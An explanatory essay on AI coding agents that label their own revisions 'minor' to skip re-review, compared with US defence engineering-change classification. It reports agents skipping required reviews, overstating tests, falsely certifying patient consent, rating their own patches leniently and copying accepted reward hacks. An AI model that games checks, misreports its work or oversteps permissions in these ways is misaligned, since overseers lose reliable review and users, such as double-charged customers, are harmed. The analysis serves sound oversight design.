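# Who decides whether a required revision is minor when AI agents work under review

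## Review loops and the exemption for minor revisions

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and lets it work through a task in many steps. Agents write software, reports and research papers this way, and their first versions contain mistakes, so the people who run them often add a review loop. One agent produces the work, a reviewer examines it and asks for changes, the agent revises it, and the reviewer checks the revision before anyone uses the result. This second check takes time and money, so some loops exempt minor revisions from it. Unless the loop's designer gives the decision to someone else, the agent that made a revision decides whether it is minor, because that agent has the work at that point.

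### From submission to acceptance

The author agent produces the work and revises it after review. The reviewer is a person or a separate agent. The harness is the ordinary software that starts an agent, gives it tools and moves work from step to step.

Superpowers, a widely used set of written instructions for coding agents, contains an unusually complete review loop, which Vincent describes in detail in *subagent-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)*. The steps below roughly follow the September 2026 version, except for step 5, which comes from other loops.

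1. The author agent finishes a task, tests it and submits it. The reviewer receives the requirements, the author's report and a diff, which is a listing of every line that the author added or removed.
2. The reviewer writes down what is wrong. Each defect or demand is a finding, and the reviewer grades it Critical, Important or Minor.
3. The reviewer gives a verdict on whether the code does what the specification asked and whether it is well made. A gap against the specification, or any Critical or Important finding, sends the work back. The author agent then owes a required revision, a change it must make before acceptance.
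4. The author agent revises. It gets the findings word for word, edits the code, reruns the tests that cover the edited part and adds an account of the fix to its report.
5. Someone classifies the revision as minor or major. The classification fixes the checks that the revision must pass.
6. A major revision goes to re-review, the second examination. A minor one goes straight to acceptance, which for software usually means a merge: the new code joins the shared version that everybody builds on.

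Vincent's loop needs no step 5 because every fix gets a re-review. The re-reviewer marks each finding as addressed or not addressed, then reads the fix to see whether it broke anything. After five rounds, the coordinating agent, which hands out the tasks, stops the loop and rules on any findings still open. Before *Superpowers 4* (2025), the instructions left room for a single review with no follow-up. That release added an instruction for the coordinating agent to run the review again after the author made its fixes.

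Under re-review, work cannot proceed until it meets a stated condition, which varies widely between designs. The design in *Adversarial Review* (2026) lets work through only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and a second agent, the critic, agrees at once. Any flaw leads to an edit and then a fresh review of the new version, so even a corrected typo is reviewed again. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an automated research system whose review loop ends by default after four rounds, or earlier if the reviewer's score passes 6 out of 10 and no critical item remains, even if lesser items are still open.

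LLVM, an open-source compiler project with mostly human contributors, has a rule close to the purest form of the exemption. When feedback arrives after a reviewer has accepted a change, the author uses "best judgement" to decide whether to apply it without comment, as with a typo, or to reopen the discussion. An author who is unsure should ask the reviewer. In the discussion of LLVM's *Update docs on code-review process* (2024), a contributor objected that this wording let authors choose whether to address late comments.

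### A payment that runs twice

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's developers ask an agent to write code that retries card payments that fail because of network faults. The agent writes a loop that sends the charge again, up to three times, whenever no confirmation arrives. The reviewer notices that the payment provider may have taken the money even though its reply was lost, so a retry could take it again. The reviewer records one finding, that a retry must never charge a customer twice, and makes it a condition of acceptance. This is a standard concern with retries, and UT Austin's *Superpowers*, a set of lecture slides, also uses a retry feature as its example and includes a question about which operations are safe to repeat after an uncertain response.

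The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the charge. If the provider receives the same key twice, it returns the result of the first charge instead of charging again. The agent edits three lines to create and send a key, then calls the revision minor, skips the re-review and merges.

The agent has put the line that creates the key inside the retry loop, so each attempt gets a new key and the provider treats it as a new charge. The fix would have worked if that line were one line higher, above the loop. The tests pass either way because they only simulate a card that the bank declines.

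### Five decisions behind one word

The agent in the example made one judgement, "minor", where the loop calls for five.

| Decision | What it settles | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the finding | How much harm the defect could do | High: customers pay twice |
| Obligation to fix | Whether the author must act before acceptance | Yes, the reviewer required it |
| Size of the revision | How much the author changed | Three lines |
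| Need for re-review | Whether somebody else must examine the revised work | The agent decided no |
| Acceptance | Whether the work goes into use | The agent merged it |

The agent decided that its edit was too small to need re-review, then accepted its own work because no other check remained. This is easy to do because people use "minor" for a harmless defect, a short edit, and a change that may skip a check. In Vincent's loop, the word describes findings. A Minor finding never enters the fix loop and goes on a list for the final review. An agent that applies the label to fixes changes the rule without noticing.

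In ordinary practice, the severity of a problem is separate from the author's obligation to fix it. Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests the label "Nit" for a small matter that the developer should technically still fix, and "Optional" for a change that may be a good idea but isn't required. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation of a commercial reviewing service, has a label for bugs that were in the code before the change under review. Such a bug can be serious without being this author's job to fix. The service's findings neither approve nor block a merge, whatever their severity, so a team that wants serious findings to block one has to write that rule into its own software. Reviewers can also misjudge severity. According to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), Superpowers changed its reviewing instructions in September after reviewers had let a crash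 pass as Minor. The specification had never mentioned the input that caused the crash.

The size of a revision depends on who makes it as well as on the finding. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the software company Imbue, describes a pipeline the company ran in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third, the fixer, dealt with the comments. In one task, the reviewer reported a memory leak, a doubled full stop and some dead code. Given a short summary of these points, the fixer changed four lines of source code and the test score stayed at 16 out of 17. Given the reviewer's full explanation of the same points, the same model restructured eight files and changed 113 lines, and the score fell to 8.

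A short edit can also be dangerous, and the payment code example is realistic in that respect. A contributor to Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, asked why a one-line change should cancel his existing approvals. Another developer, Dirk Pranke, answered that a single line can introduce an error or even something malicious. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes how an attacker could wait for approval and then add harmful code just before the merge.

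A fix can also introduce new defects. In another of Imbue's tasks, a strong model had corrected a colour-parsing bug and every test passed. The reviewer asked only for more tests. The fixer, a weaker model, added them, but it also rewrote the rounding arithmetic and broke an existing test. It said the failing test was unrelated to its changes and shipped the code. The pipeline ended there, so no reviewer saw the rewrite. Imbue also took 15 tasks that the first agent had solved completely. The reviewer raised issues in 8 of them, and after the fixes one of the 15 had got worse. Because the sample is small and the fixer started without the first agent's working context, the figure is weak evidence of how often an author agent damages its own work. But the colour-parsing case shows that a harmless request can lead to a harmful edit. Vincent's instructions give this risk as the reason for re-reviewing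 small fixes: "Unreviewed fixes are how regressions land."

### Why loops have an exemption at all

Given that evidence, a team could re-review everything, as *Adversarial Review* does. The objections are mostly cost and delay. Anthropic says a review by its service costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average, and a team that reviews every new upload pays that price each time. That is hard to justify when the only change is a corrected spelling in a comment.

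The waiting is worse with human reviewers. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, apenwarr (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a bug fix that takes half an hour to write takes about five hours to get through a colleague's review, with nearly all of the extra time spent waiting. He says he knows of no theory behind the factor of ten. He adds that an agent able to write the fix in three minutes still waits the same five hours. Zou (2025), the Chromium contributor, reported in *Gerrit drops +1 votes for trivial change* that landing a small change could take several days when he and his reviewers worked in different time zones, because each trivial edit reset their votes.

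Large software projects let the reviewer waive the second round of review. Chromium's *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones* tells reviewers not to require one for trivial changes. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* describes approving a change with comments still open, which can save a developer a whole day of waiting. Leaving the decision to the reviewer removes the most obvious weakness, that authors could exempt their own revisions. But the reviewer still waives the second look before the revision exists, and so has judged only the request. Imbue's reviewer, who asked for a few extra tests, could reasonably have waived the second look.

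Attention is also scarce. Reviewers who must comment on everything raise trivial points, and each one can start another round. In March 2026 Superpowers had loops for reviewing specifications and plans as well as code. Claude (2026), in *Superpowers v5.0.4*, a release note that Anthropic's model wrote at Vincent's request, reported that reviewers forced new rounds over missing checkboxes, so much so that reviewing a complex specification could use more tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than writing it. Nine days later the project removed the specification and plan loops. Claude (2026), in *Superpowers v5.0.6*, attributed the removal to a comparison of plans written with and without the loop, which found identical quality scores across five versions with five trials each. The loop had added about 25 minutes and doubled the running time, according to *github obra/superpowers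 v5.0.6*.

This is evidence that some re-review has no benefit. But it concerns plans, which a later step still tests against working code, and the project kept its review loops for code. Those loops can also run too long. Releasebot's copy of the October notes mentions a session in which the coordinating agent lost the five-round limit from its memory and ran 18 rounds of fixes on one task.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further, arguing that approval by an agent is enough for the vast majority of changes and that "requiring more is waste", with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Someone would still have to sort the high-risk changes from the rest. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) is more careful and asks for evidence about where a system can skip review. Whether skipping re-review is worthwhile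 depends on how often small revisions go wrong and how much harm each failure does, so the answer will differ between a shop whose mistakes could charge customers twice and a team fixing typos in a manual.

### What the author agent gains

Exempting minor revisions from re-review can make sense for the project as a whole, but it can still be a bad idea to let the author agent decide which revisions are minor. The agent has a task to finish. From the agent's perspective, a re-review can only delay the work or send it back. The agent can avoid the re-review by calling the revision minor, with no downside for itself, and if the label is wrong, someone else discovers the mistake later.

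None of this requires dishonesty. The agent that put the key inside the loop believed that the fix worked, and it classified the revision with the same misunderstanding that had caused the error. Yang and colleagues, however, write that an author agent will try to deceive its reviewers to raise its score quickly, so they built extra checks. Vincent's instructions cover milder behavior. They list the excuse that a fix was small and can skip re-review, and they warn the coordinating agent against telling a reviewer in advance that a problem is "at most Minor", a phrase Vincent attributes mostly to the wish to avoid another round. Downgrading a finding or revision means treating it as less serious than the reviewer or the rule makes it. Agents do skip required steps in practice.

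### The same problem in engineering

Engineers dealt with self-classified changes long before AI agents existed. In configuration management, they record a product's approved design and control every change to it. The approved version is called the baseline, and engineers describe and judge each change against it. (In the payment example, the natural baseline for the revision is the code the reviewer last examined. Vincent's re-reviewer compares a fix with the same version.) A change control board, drawn from departments such as design, production and quality, decides whether to accept a proposed change. Full board review is slow, so organisations sort changes into classes and use a shorter process for minor ones.

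Defence, civil aviation and pharmaceuticals ran into the difficulty early. A government buys an aircraft, or a regulator approves a drug, based on a particular design or manufacturing process. The manufacturer then keeps changing it for decades, because a supplier closes, a part wears out too soon or a cheaper process becomes available. Most of these changes are harmless, and no authority has the staff to examine them all in full. But a different fastener or solvent can matter a great deal. The manufacturer's own engineers are best placed to know when it does, but their employer pays for a longer approval process whenever they call a change major.

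## How agents skip required steps and misjudge their own work

Software teams have started to report the same difficulty with AI agents. The Superpowers user moskhome5 described a session in which the coordinating agent skipped every review its instructions required (*subagent-driven-development*, issue 995 on the project's public tracker). The user was building a web feature from page templates, JavaScript and style sheets, and the work was split into eight tasks. Each task was supposed to be reviewed twice, first against the specification and then for quality. The coordinating agent justified skipping the reviews for tasks 1 to 4 by calling the work "trivial JSON edits" (JSON is a text format for data and settings). For tasks 5 to 7, it relied on checklists that the author agents had filled in about their own work. The report gives no reason for task 8.

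The feature then failed when the files were used together. The agents had used different names for the same page element, and styles meant for one component changed others. The author agents had all reported that their work passed and was ready to commit. According to moskhome5, those reports were accurate about what each agent had built but did not cover the failures between files.

This is one user's account, and it describes more than skipped reviews. The coordinating agent also ran several agents at once on files that depended on each other, and it left browser testing until the last task. The user, moskhome5, thinks that loading the page for 30 seconds after each task would have caught every bug. The agent admitted the omissions when the user confronted it, but a model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused them.

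The case is still useful because nothing in the user's account suggests that the instructions exempted trivial edits. The agent made up the exemption and used it to skip a first review, which is a more basic check than re-review. moskhome5 responded with a written rule that allows no exceptions for "trivial" tasks. That rule still depends on the agent following it, whereas software could block a skipped step.

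### Forgetting, misjudging and downgrading

An agent can skip the re-review of a revision for different reasons. It may forget the step because the instruction is no longer in the model's context or is too far back to affect the next action. It may honestly mistake the revision for a minor one, as in the payment example. Or it may knowingly label the revision minor to get the work accepted sooner.

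A downgrade can be called "motivated" if the agent's label for the same revision changes when the agent has more or less to gain by calling it minor. This test is behavioural, so it doesn't require a view on whether a model wants anything.

Anyone building a review loop needs to know why an agent breaks a rule, because the right fix depends on the cause. A well-timed reminder can fix forgetting, but it does little for an agent that sees the rule and misapplies it. A clearer definition of "minor" helps with misjudgement, but much less with an agent that chooses labels according to what is rewarded. Most available studies count broken rules in recorded runs, and a count alone can't distinguish these causes.

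### Steps that go missing

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 16 everyday programming scenarios, each with a task and a sequence of instructions. In each scenario, a language model plays the user once in a neutral mood and once in a bad one, so each coding agent produces 32 recorded sessions. Another model, GPT-5.4, writes reviews of the sessions.

At least 15 of the 32 reviews of instruction-following for an agent running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reported a breakdown in the required sequence. These breakdowns included skipping or merging steps (in one case jumping from step 2 to step 8), editing files before the user had approved the plan, and continuing past a required stop. The figure describes a single system that ranked twelfth of 17 overall, and Podivilov and colleagues have not yet formally measured how well their model judge agrees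 with people.

In 13 of the same 32 sessions, the reviews found that the agent had overstated its checks or made claims nobody could verify. It reported clean results after explicit failures, and once it announced a bug fix that did not appear in the recorded changes. This finding may matter more for self-classification, because an author agent that calls a revision minor "because the tests pass" is relying on this kind of report.

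An agent that skips required steps can also appear to perform well. Podivilov and colleagues compared two DeepSeek models with nearly equal overall scores. V4 Flash ignored more of the required steps and pauses than V4 Pro but finished more of the work. Some of that advantage came from speed, since Flash generated text more than twice as fast. A team that chose between them by counting finished tasks would still tend to pick Flash, even though it followed the required process less reliably.

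In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) measured omissions without using a model as judge. They turned procedural manuals into 285 tasks with checks that ordinary software can apply to the record of an agent's tool calls. One check requires the agent to look up the inventory before it sends somebody to fetch an item from the warehouse. They ran six models five times on every task and sorted the 10,895 failed checks.

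In 6,349 of the failed checks, or 58%, the agent never made a required call. In another 18%, it never made a call that some other step had to precede or follow. The agent made the right calls in the wrong order in only 2%. One bad run can fail several checks, so these are not shares of runs. A call with the wrong details also counts as missing. The models were mostly small, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the strongest current agents skip a step.

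Most of the missing calls were lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item on an order. The strongest open model in the test made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and did not change it in any of its five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order once and then moved to change it, also in all five attempts. An author agent makes a similar mistake when it calls a revision minor before checking which other code depends on the lines it changed.

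Neither study shows why the agents skipped steps. They may have lost track of the manual or treated the steps as unnecessary, and the records fit both explanations equally well.

### Right result, wrong route

A team that judges its agents only by results will miss many of these omissions. Three benchmarks scored the result and the procedure separately.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models three times each on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. The agent must, for example, get the patient's consent before sharing medical records. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In these tasks, an agent can file a customer's dispute correctly but still omit a notice that the regulations require. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma,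 Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduced AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check recorded sessions against them. The paper applied the tool to simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies.

| Study | Runs with the right result | Of these, runs that broke a rule | What checked the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 921 | 254 (28%) | Software, at each action |
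| Yu and colleagues | 582 | 466 (80%) | Software and a model judge |
| Sharma and colleagues | 58 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet only) | 48 (83%) | A model judge |

The two high percentages need careful interpretation. In 449 of the 723 violations AgentPex found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke a single message-format rule by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which is usually harmless. Sharma and colleagues also found more serious omissions, including 30 cases in which Claude didn't check that a change had worked and seven in which o4-mini altered an account without verifying the customer's identity. All three models they tested are now old.

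In the customer-service study, the model judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs, so the 80% depends heavily on that judge. A human expert who reviewed 120 sessions agreed with about 95% of its failure verdicts, but the team had used those sessions to refine the judge. The 28% from BABA-Bench is the most reliable of the three figures because software did all the checking. But it measures consent and evidence in healthcare administration, which is fairly different from code review.

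Vasudevan and colleagues also did the most to investigate why agents break rules. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much. In 76% of runs, the agent opened a guide that explains when it must obtain consent, yet 29% of those runs still contained a permission breach, compared with 39% of runs in which it didn't open the guide. The agents were not running out of time either, since the first breach typically came 42% of the way through a run.

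Breaking rules did not save effort overall either. Runs that reached the result but broke a rule took 80 steps on average, against 56 for valid ones. Part of that gap reflects harder cases, but when the same model attempted the same case, the rule-breaking run was still about six steps longer. This is only limited evidence that breaking rules doesn't save effort, because a longer run offers more chances to break a rule, and an agent can save effort at one step while wasting it at others.

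A model that missed a permission in a case also usually missed one again on another attempt. In seven hard cases, agents reached the result 52 times without a single clean run, and nearly all of them missed the same permission. When the researchers reduced how much one model, Muse Spark 1.2, could reason, its rate of correct results fell by 8.5 percentage points and its rate of clean runs fell by 27. Two models had clean-run rates of 30% and 44% without help, and above 90% when they received a verified route through each case. These results suggest that the agents could carry out the procedure but often misjudged what it required in a particular situation.

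In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter and gave the agent permission to contact their primary care office. The agent then ticked a box on a form to certify that the patient had reviewed when this permission would end and how to revoke it, though it had never discussed either with the patient. All 16 runs that completed the case included this false entry. The agent later cited the same consent when it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, although the consent covered only the primary care office. An author agent similarly goes beyond its permission if it treats approval of the first version as approval of the revision.

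The AgentPex study contains a closer parallel to the excuse about trivial edits. Its rules required agents to use a calculator tool, but in 11 instances an agent did the calculation in its message instead. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent may be treating the tool call as unnecessary and saving time or tokens. That is plausible, but the records show only what the agent did, so the word "willful" in the paper's title is an interpretation.

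### Rating a patch the model has just written

An agent that remembers to classify its revision still has to judge whether it is minor, and agents tend to judge their own work too favorably. In BABA-Bench, agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries that the case was complete, but 233 of those summaries came from runs that had not reached every required result.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested where some of this generosity comes from. A chat model works through a conversation divided into turns, some from the user and some from the model itself, which developers call the assistant. The researchers asked models to rate patches, which are proposed code changes, and varied where the patch appeared:

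- In the baseline condition, a new conversation begins and the patch is in the user's turn.
- In the same-turn condition, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- In the previous-turn condition, the patch stands in the conversation as the assistant's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

A review loop can easily reproduce the last two conditions. An author agent that ends its report on a fix with "this is a minor change" is rating its work in the same turn. If the harness instead prompts the agent to classify the change later in the same conversation, the agent is in the previous-turn condition.

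For the main coding test, Khullar and colleagues took real bug reports from open-source projects and kept those that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each tested model wrote a patch and rated its correctness out of 10. The projects' own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. Then

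AUROC = P(the passing patch gets the higher rating) + ½ P(the two ratings are equal).

A value of 1 means that the ratings always put the passing patch first, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For patches written by GPT-5, the value was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Counting a tie as half an error, GPT-5 therefore misordered about 1 pair in 100 when it saw its patches in a new conversation, compared with 8 to 11 in 100 in the conversation that had produced them.

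These scores are still good, but ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones, so the bias was largest for the work that most needed rechecking.

Other tests produced larger shifts. The researchers planted comments in code that told the model to write something insecure, kept the patches in which it had complied, and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had sent the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

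Telling a model who wrote a patch usually made little difference to the score it gave. Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline layout and changed only the wording of the prompt, which said that the model had written the patch, named another model as the author, or named nobody. The average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale.

Placing the patch in the assistant's turn was not enough to cause the bias either, at least in the coding test. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches there, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the patch itself and then saw it as its own earlier output. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an answer acts as a commitment, and that training a model to behave coherently may make its later ratings consistent with what it has already done, but they leave the mechanism to future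 work. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Moving the patch into a new conversation is therefore an easy way to avoid most of the problem, even if the same model does the rating. For the same reason, a developer who tests an agent's self-review on somebody else's patches will probably overestimate how well the agent reviews its own.

The models in the study, which range from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku (both from 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), are no longer current. The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task. The conversations were short, so the size of the effect in a working session of several hours is unknown. Nobody asked the models to sort revisions into minor and major, although rating correctness or risk is a large part of that decision.

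In the coding test, the models misjudged in the author's favour without any evident incentive, since nothing depended on the rating. Agents can also err the other way and give in to mistaken criticism. Bias in the author's favour could help to explain the checklists that author agents completed about their own code in moskhome5's session. It doesn't explain why the coordinating agent accepted those checklists, since other agents had done the work.

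### Copying a shortcut that was accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence about incentives from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

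When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A smaller comparison is more informative about motive. Vaid gave 68 single agents an empty record and one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of them cheated, compared with four of 68 agents given an empty record without that sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, and neither had a cheat to copy because their records were empty. The agents cheated more when told what would be accepted, as one would expect from motivated downgrading.

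In the team experiments, agents may also have copied a teammate's cheat because it showed them how to pass. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat provided a working method as well as a sign that the system tolerated cheating. This may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

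Warnings from honest teammates were also less effective when the record showed an earlier cheat as accepted. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the earlier cheat had no label.

The habit carried over to new work within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate was only 39% when a new agent took over with just the first agent's written notes, so a new conversation removed most of the effect, as it did with self-rating.

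After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

An author agent in a review loop can always send its revision to re-review and usually loses only time, so it should be less tempted to skip that step than Vaid's agents, which could not pass honestly, were to cheat. But many coding agents read a project's history and notes before they start work. If those include revisions that somebody labelled minor and merged without re-review, later agents have an accepted example to copy. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents copy a lenient label as readily as they copy a cheat.

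### The missing experiment

A limited search found no controlled study of agents that reclassify a reviewer's findings. The studies above cover related behaviour, namely leaving out steps, rating patches and exploiting a faulty test.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Independent reviewers could agree on the correct class of each revision in a set, and author agents could then classify the same revisions. Researchers would tell some agents that minor revisions skip re-review, and others that every revision is re-reviewed regardless of its label. If the first group labeled more revisions "minor", the incentive would account for the difference. Researchers could estimate the self-attribution effect by having some agents classify their own revisions in a new conversation. To measure forgetting, they would have to leave the agent to start the classification itself, and compare runs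 with and without a reminder just before that point.

The direct evidence so far consists of field reports, such as moskhome5's, and the excuses listed in Vincent's instructions. It shows that agents sometimes decide to skip a review because the work looks small, but not how often they do so.

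## Defence: the contractor proposes a class and the government checks it

When an author agent calls its own revision minor, that decision is usually final because nobody else has to agree. A US defence contractor also classifies its own changes, but only as a proposal. A government engineer reviews the classification, and if the engineer and the contractor disagree, the government decides.

The contractor uses DD Form 1692, the Engineering Change Proposal. Class I means major and Class II means minor. Newer documents often use only "major" and "minor". The Air Force has done so since a 2019 update to *Change Control* (2014), its description of the process.

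### The path of a proposal

Suppose a contractor builds radar sets for the Navy, and the supplier of their cooling pump goes out of business. The pump is on a source control drawing, which lists the only approved suppliers of a part. The contractor's engineers find another firm whose pump has the same dimensions and output, and want to add it to the drawing. The steps below combine the government's purchasing rules with the Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* (2018).

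1. An engineer at the contractor describes the change and the need for it, gives it a priority (emergency, urgent or routine) and enters the class in block 5 of the form.
2. Somebody with authority to submit proposals signs the form and sends it to the government.
3. An engineer in the contract administration office, which oversees the contractor's work for the buyer, checks the class and sends comments to the office that awarded the contract.
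4. An official recommends approval, disapproval or approval with modifications.
5. The Configuration Approval Authority, which has the power to decide, chooses one of the same three outcomes. A change control board, which the department calls a configuration control board, considers the proposal, and its directive or minutes describe any modifications.
6. Once the government has authorised the change under the contract, the contractor releases the revised drawing and starts to fit the new pumps.

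This is the path of a major change. A minor one can often stop after step 3.

Step 3 comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. Under the FAR's *Contract administration functions* (2026), the contract administration office reviews proposals "for proper classification". It reviews the need for the change, the adequacy of the design and the effects on quality, reliability, schedule and cost only "when required". The class is therefore the only thing the office is supposed to check on every proposal it handles. The government's rewrite of this part of the FAR, *Contract Administration and Audit Services*, keeps the sentence word for word.

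Sometimes the contractor has to revise the proposal, which is the closest parallel to an agent's revision after review. The contractor must resubmit the whole package for a major revision but may attach only the new or changed pages for a minor one. It must mark what differs from the original in both cases, and for a minor revision it must also show the text before and after. The instructions list correcting errors, updating prices and adding or deleting information as examples of minor revisions. They don't specify who decides whether a revision is minor, so the decision probably falls to whoever prepares it. This is surprisingly loose, since the reviewer could need the information that was deleted.

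### A list of effects

The Department of Defense defines a major change by its effects. A change is major if it does any of the following:

- It takes the product outside the specified limits for an approved requirement, such as safety or reliability.
- It affects an approved baseline. There are three: the functional baseline (what the whole system must do), the allocated baseline (what each part of it must do) and the product baseline (the detailed design).
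- It affects compatibility with connected products, or any of 21 further matters. These include performance, weight, operator training, the interchangeability of parts, the need to modify units already delivered, and the supplier of an item on a source control drawing.
- It affects the customer's cost, price or delivery date, even if it does none of the above.

A minor change does none of these things.

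The new pump stays within every specified limit, weighs the same, fits the same mounting and needs no new training or manuals. The engineer might find it harder to decide whether the radar needs new qualification tests, which is another item on the list. But the pump's supplier is on a source control drawing, and that alone makes the change major. The engineer doesn't have to judge whether the new pump is as good as the old one, because the people who review the proposal will do that.

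The size of the change is irrelevant too, and the contractor might add only one company name to one drawing. In the payment example, the agent called its revision minor because it had edited three lines. A list of effects that included, say, "anything that determines whether a customer pays" would have sent the revision to re-review.

This works well for the pump because anyone can check whether a supplier's name is on a source control drawing. Other entries on the list need judgement. Durability is one of them, so if the contractor changes the coating on a bracket, somebody has to predict whether the bracket will corrode sooner. To call the change minor, the engineer must conclude that it affects nothing on the list. An engineer who has overlooked an effect, like the agent in the payment example, will reach that conclusion just as confidently.

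The last five of the 21 matters seem out of place. They include that the change "corrects deficiencies" and that it prevents a delay in production. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management* (1992), an older standard usually called MIL-STD-973, lists nearly the same five points as good reasons for proposing a major change, but the current instructions list them as effects that make a change major. Read literally, this makes any change that corrects a deficiency major. Contractors and officials presumably read the entry more narrowly, or no correction to a drawing could be minor. But a team that copied the list into a review loop would have no minor revisions, because every required revision corrects a deficiency.

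The written definition of a minor change has also become narrower. Under the 1992 standard, a minor change could alter the hardware, for example by substituting a material, provided that it affected nothing on the list. The department now uses an industry standard, EIA-649-1, in contracts. The Space and Missile Systems Center, then the Air Force's office for buying satellites and rockets, reprinted that standard's clause on minor changes in *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015). Under the clause, the supplier assigns the minor class, but only to "administrative or documentation clarifications and corrections". The center also added a definition of a major change for its own contracts, because EIA-649-1 originally had none of its own and relied on the form's instructions.

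### What concurrence means

The 1992 standard also contains the most detailed rules on concurrence. The department cancelled it in September 2000, so the rules described here are no longer in force, although contractors and officials still use the word "concurrence".

When the government concurred in a Class II change, it agreed with the classification but did not approve the change itself. A government engineer evaluated the change technically, but only to decide whether "minor" was the right class.

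| Change | What the government decided | When the contractor could act |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Whether to approve the change | After authorisation under the contract |
| Class II, usual case | Whether the class was right | With concurrence, or earlier at its own risk |
| Class II, contract requires approval | Whether to approve the change | After approval |
| Class II, contractor doesn't hold the original drawings | Whether to approve the change | After approval |

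The contractor usually had to obtain the government's concurrence before or when it released the change. If it put the change into production before hearing back, it took "total risk", which in practice meant paying to undo the work if the government disagreed. That threat deters a company with money to lose, but an author agent has no money, so letting it go ahead "at its own risk" puts the risk on somebody else.

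If the government disagreed with the contractor about the class, the government made the final decision. A change the contractor called minor could then need full approval, which had a target of 48 hours for emergency proposals, 30 days for urgent ones and 90 days for routine ones. A contractor could therefore save up to about three months by calling a routine change minor.

Contractors sometimes had a reason to call a change major, though. Any change that affected the government's costs was Class I, or major, so a contractor that wanted more money for its work had to propose one. An author agent has no comparable reason to call a revision major.

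The standard had one exception for repairs that couldn't wait. If a contractor discovered during installation or checkout that parts were incompatible, it could fix them at once, unless the contract prohibited this. It had to notify the government within 48 hours and send a formal Class I proposal within 30 days. It could change only the units at the location where it found the fault, and again it carried the risk unless the government caused the problem.

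Typing errors in a specification received almost the opposite treatment. The contractor could correct them only as part of a technical change to the same specification. This avoided a separate round of approval for typing errors without creating an exemption that somebody could stretch to cover a real change.

The Department of Defense's *Configuration Control*, a standard from the 1980s, already had the same basic sequence. The originator chose a class. After its review, the government either ruled on the change or stated whether it agreed with the classification.

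### Who controls the baseline

These rules applied only to design documents that the government had approved or written into the contract. Below that level, the contractor could change its own design without proposing anything to the government. The first step for any change was therefore to establish whether it affected a government-controlled baseline.

The last row of the table follows from the same idea. If the contract required the contractor to build to drawings that somebody else held, the contractor had no authority to alter the design, and even a Class II change needed approval. The rules on spare parts also depended on who controlled the design documents. A contractor that controlled them could replace a non-repairable part with a substitute already authorised in a military specification without a change proposal, unless the part was going into equipment due for verification and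 reliability tests. A contractor that didn't control them had to submit at least a Class II change.

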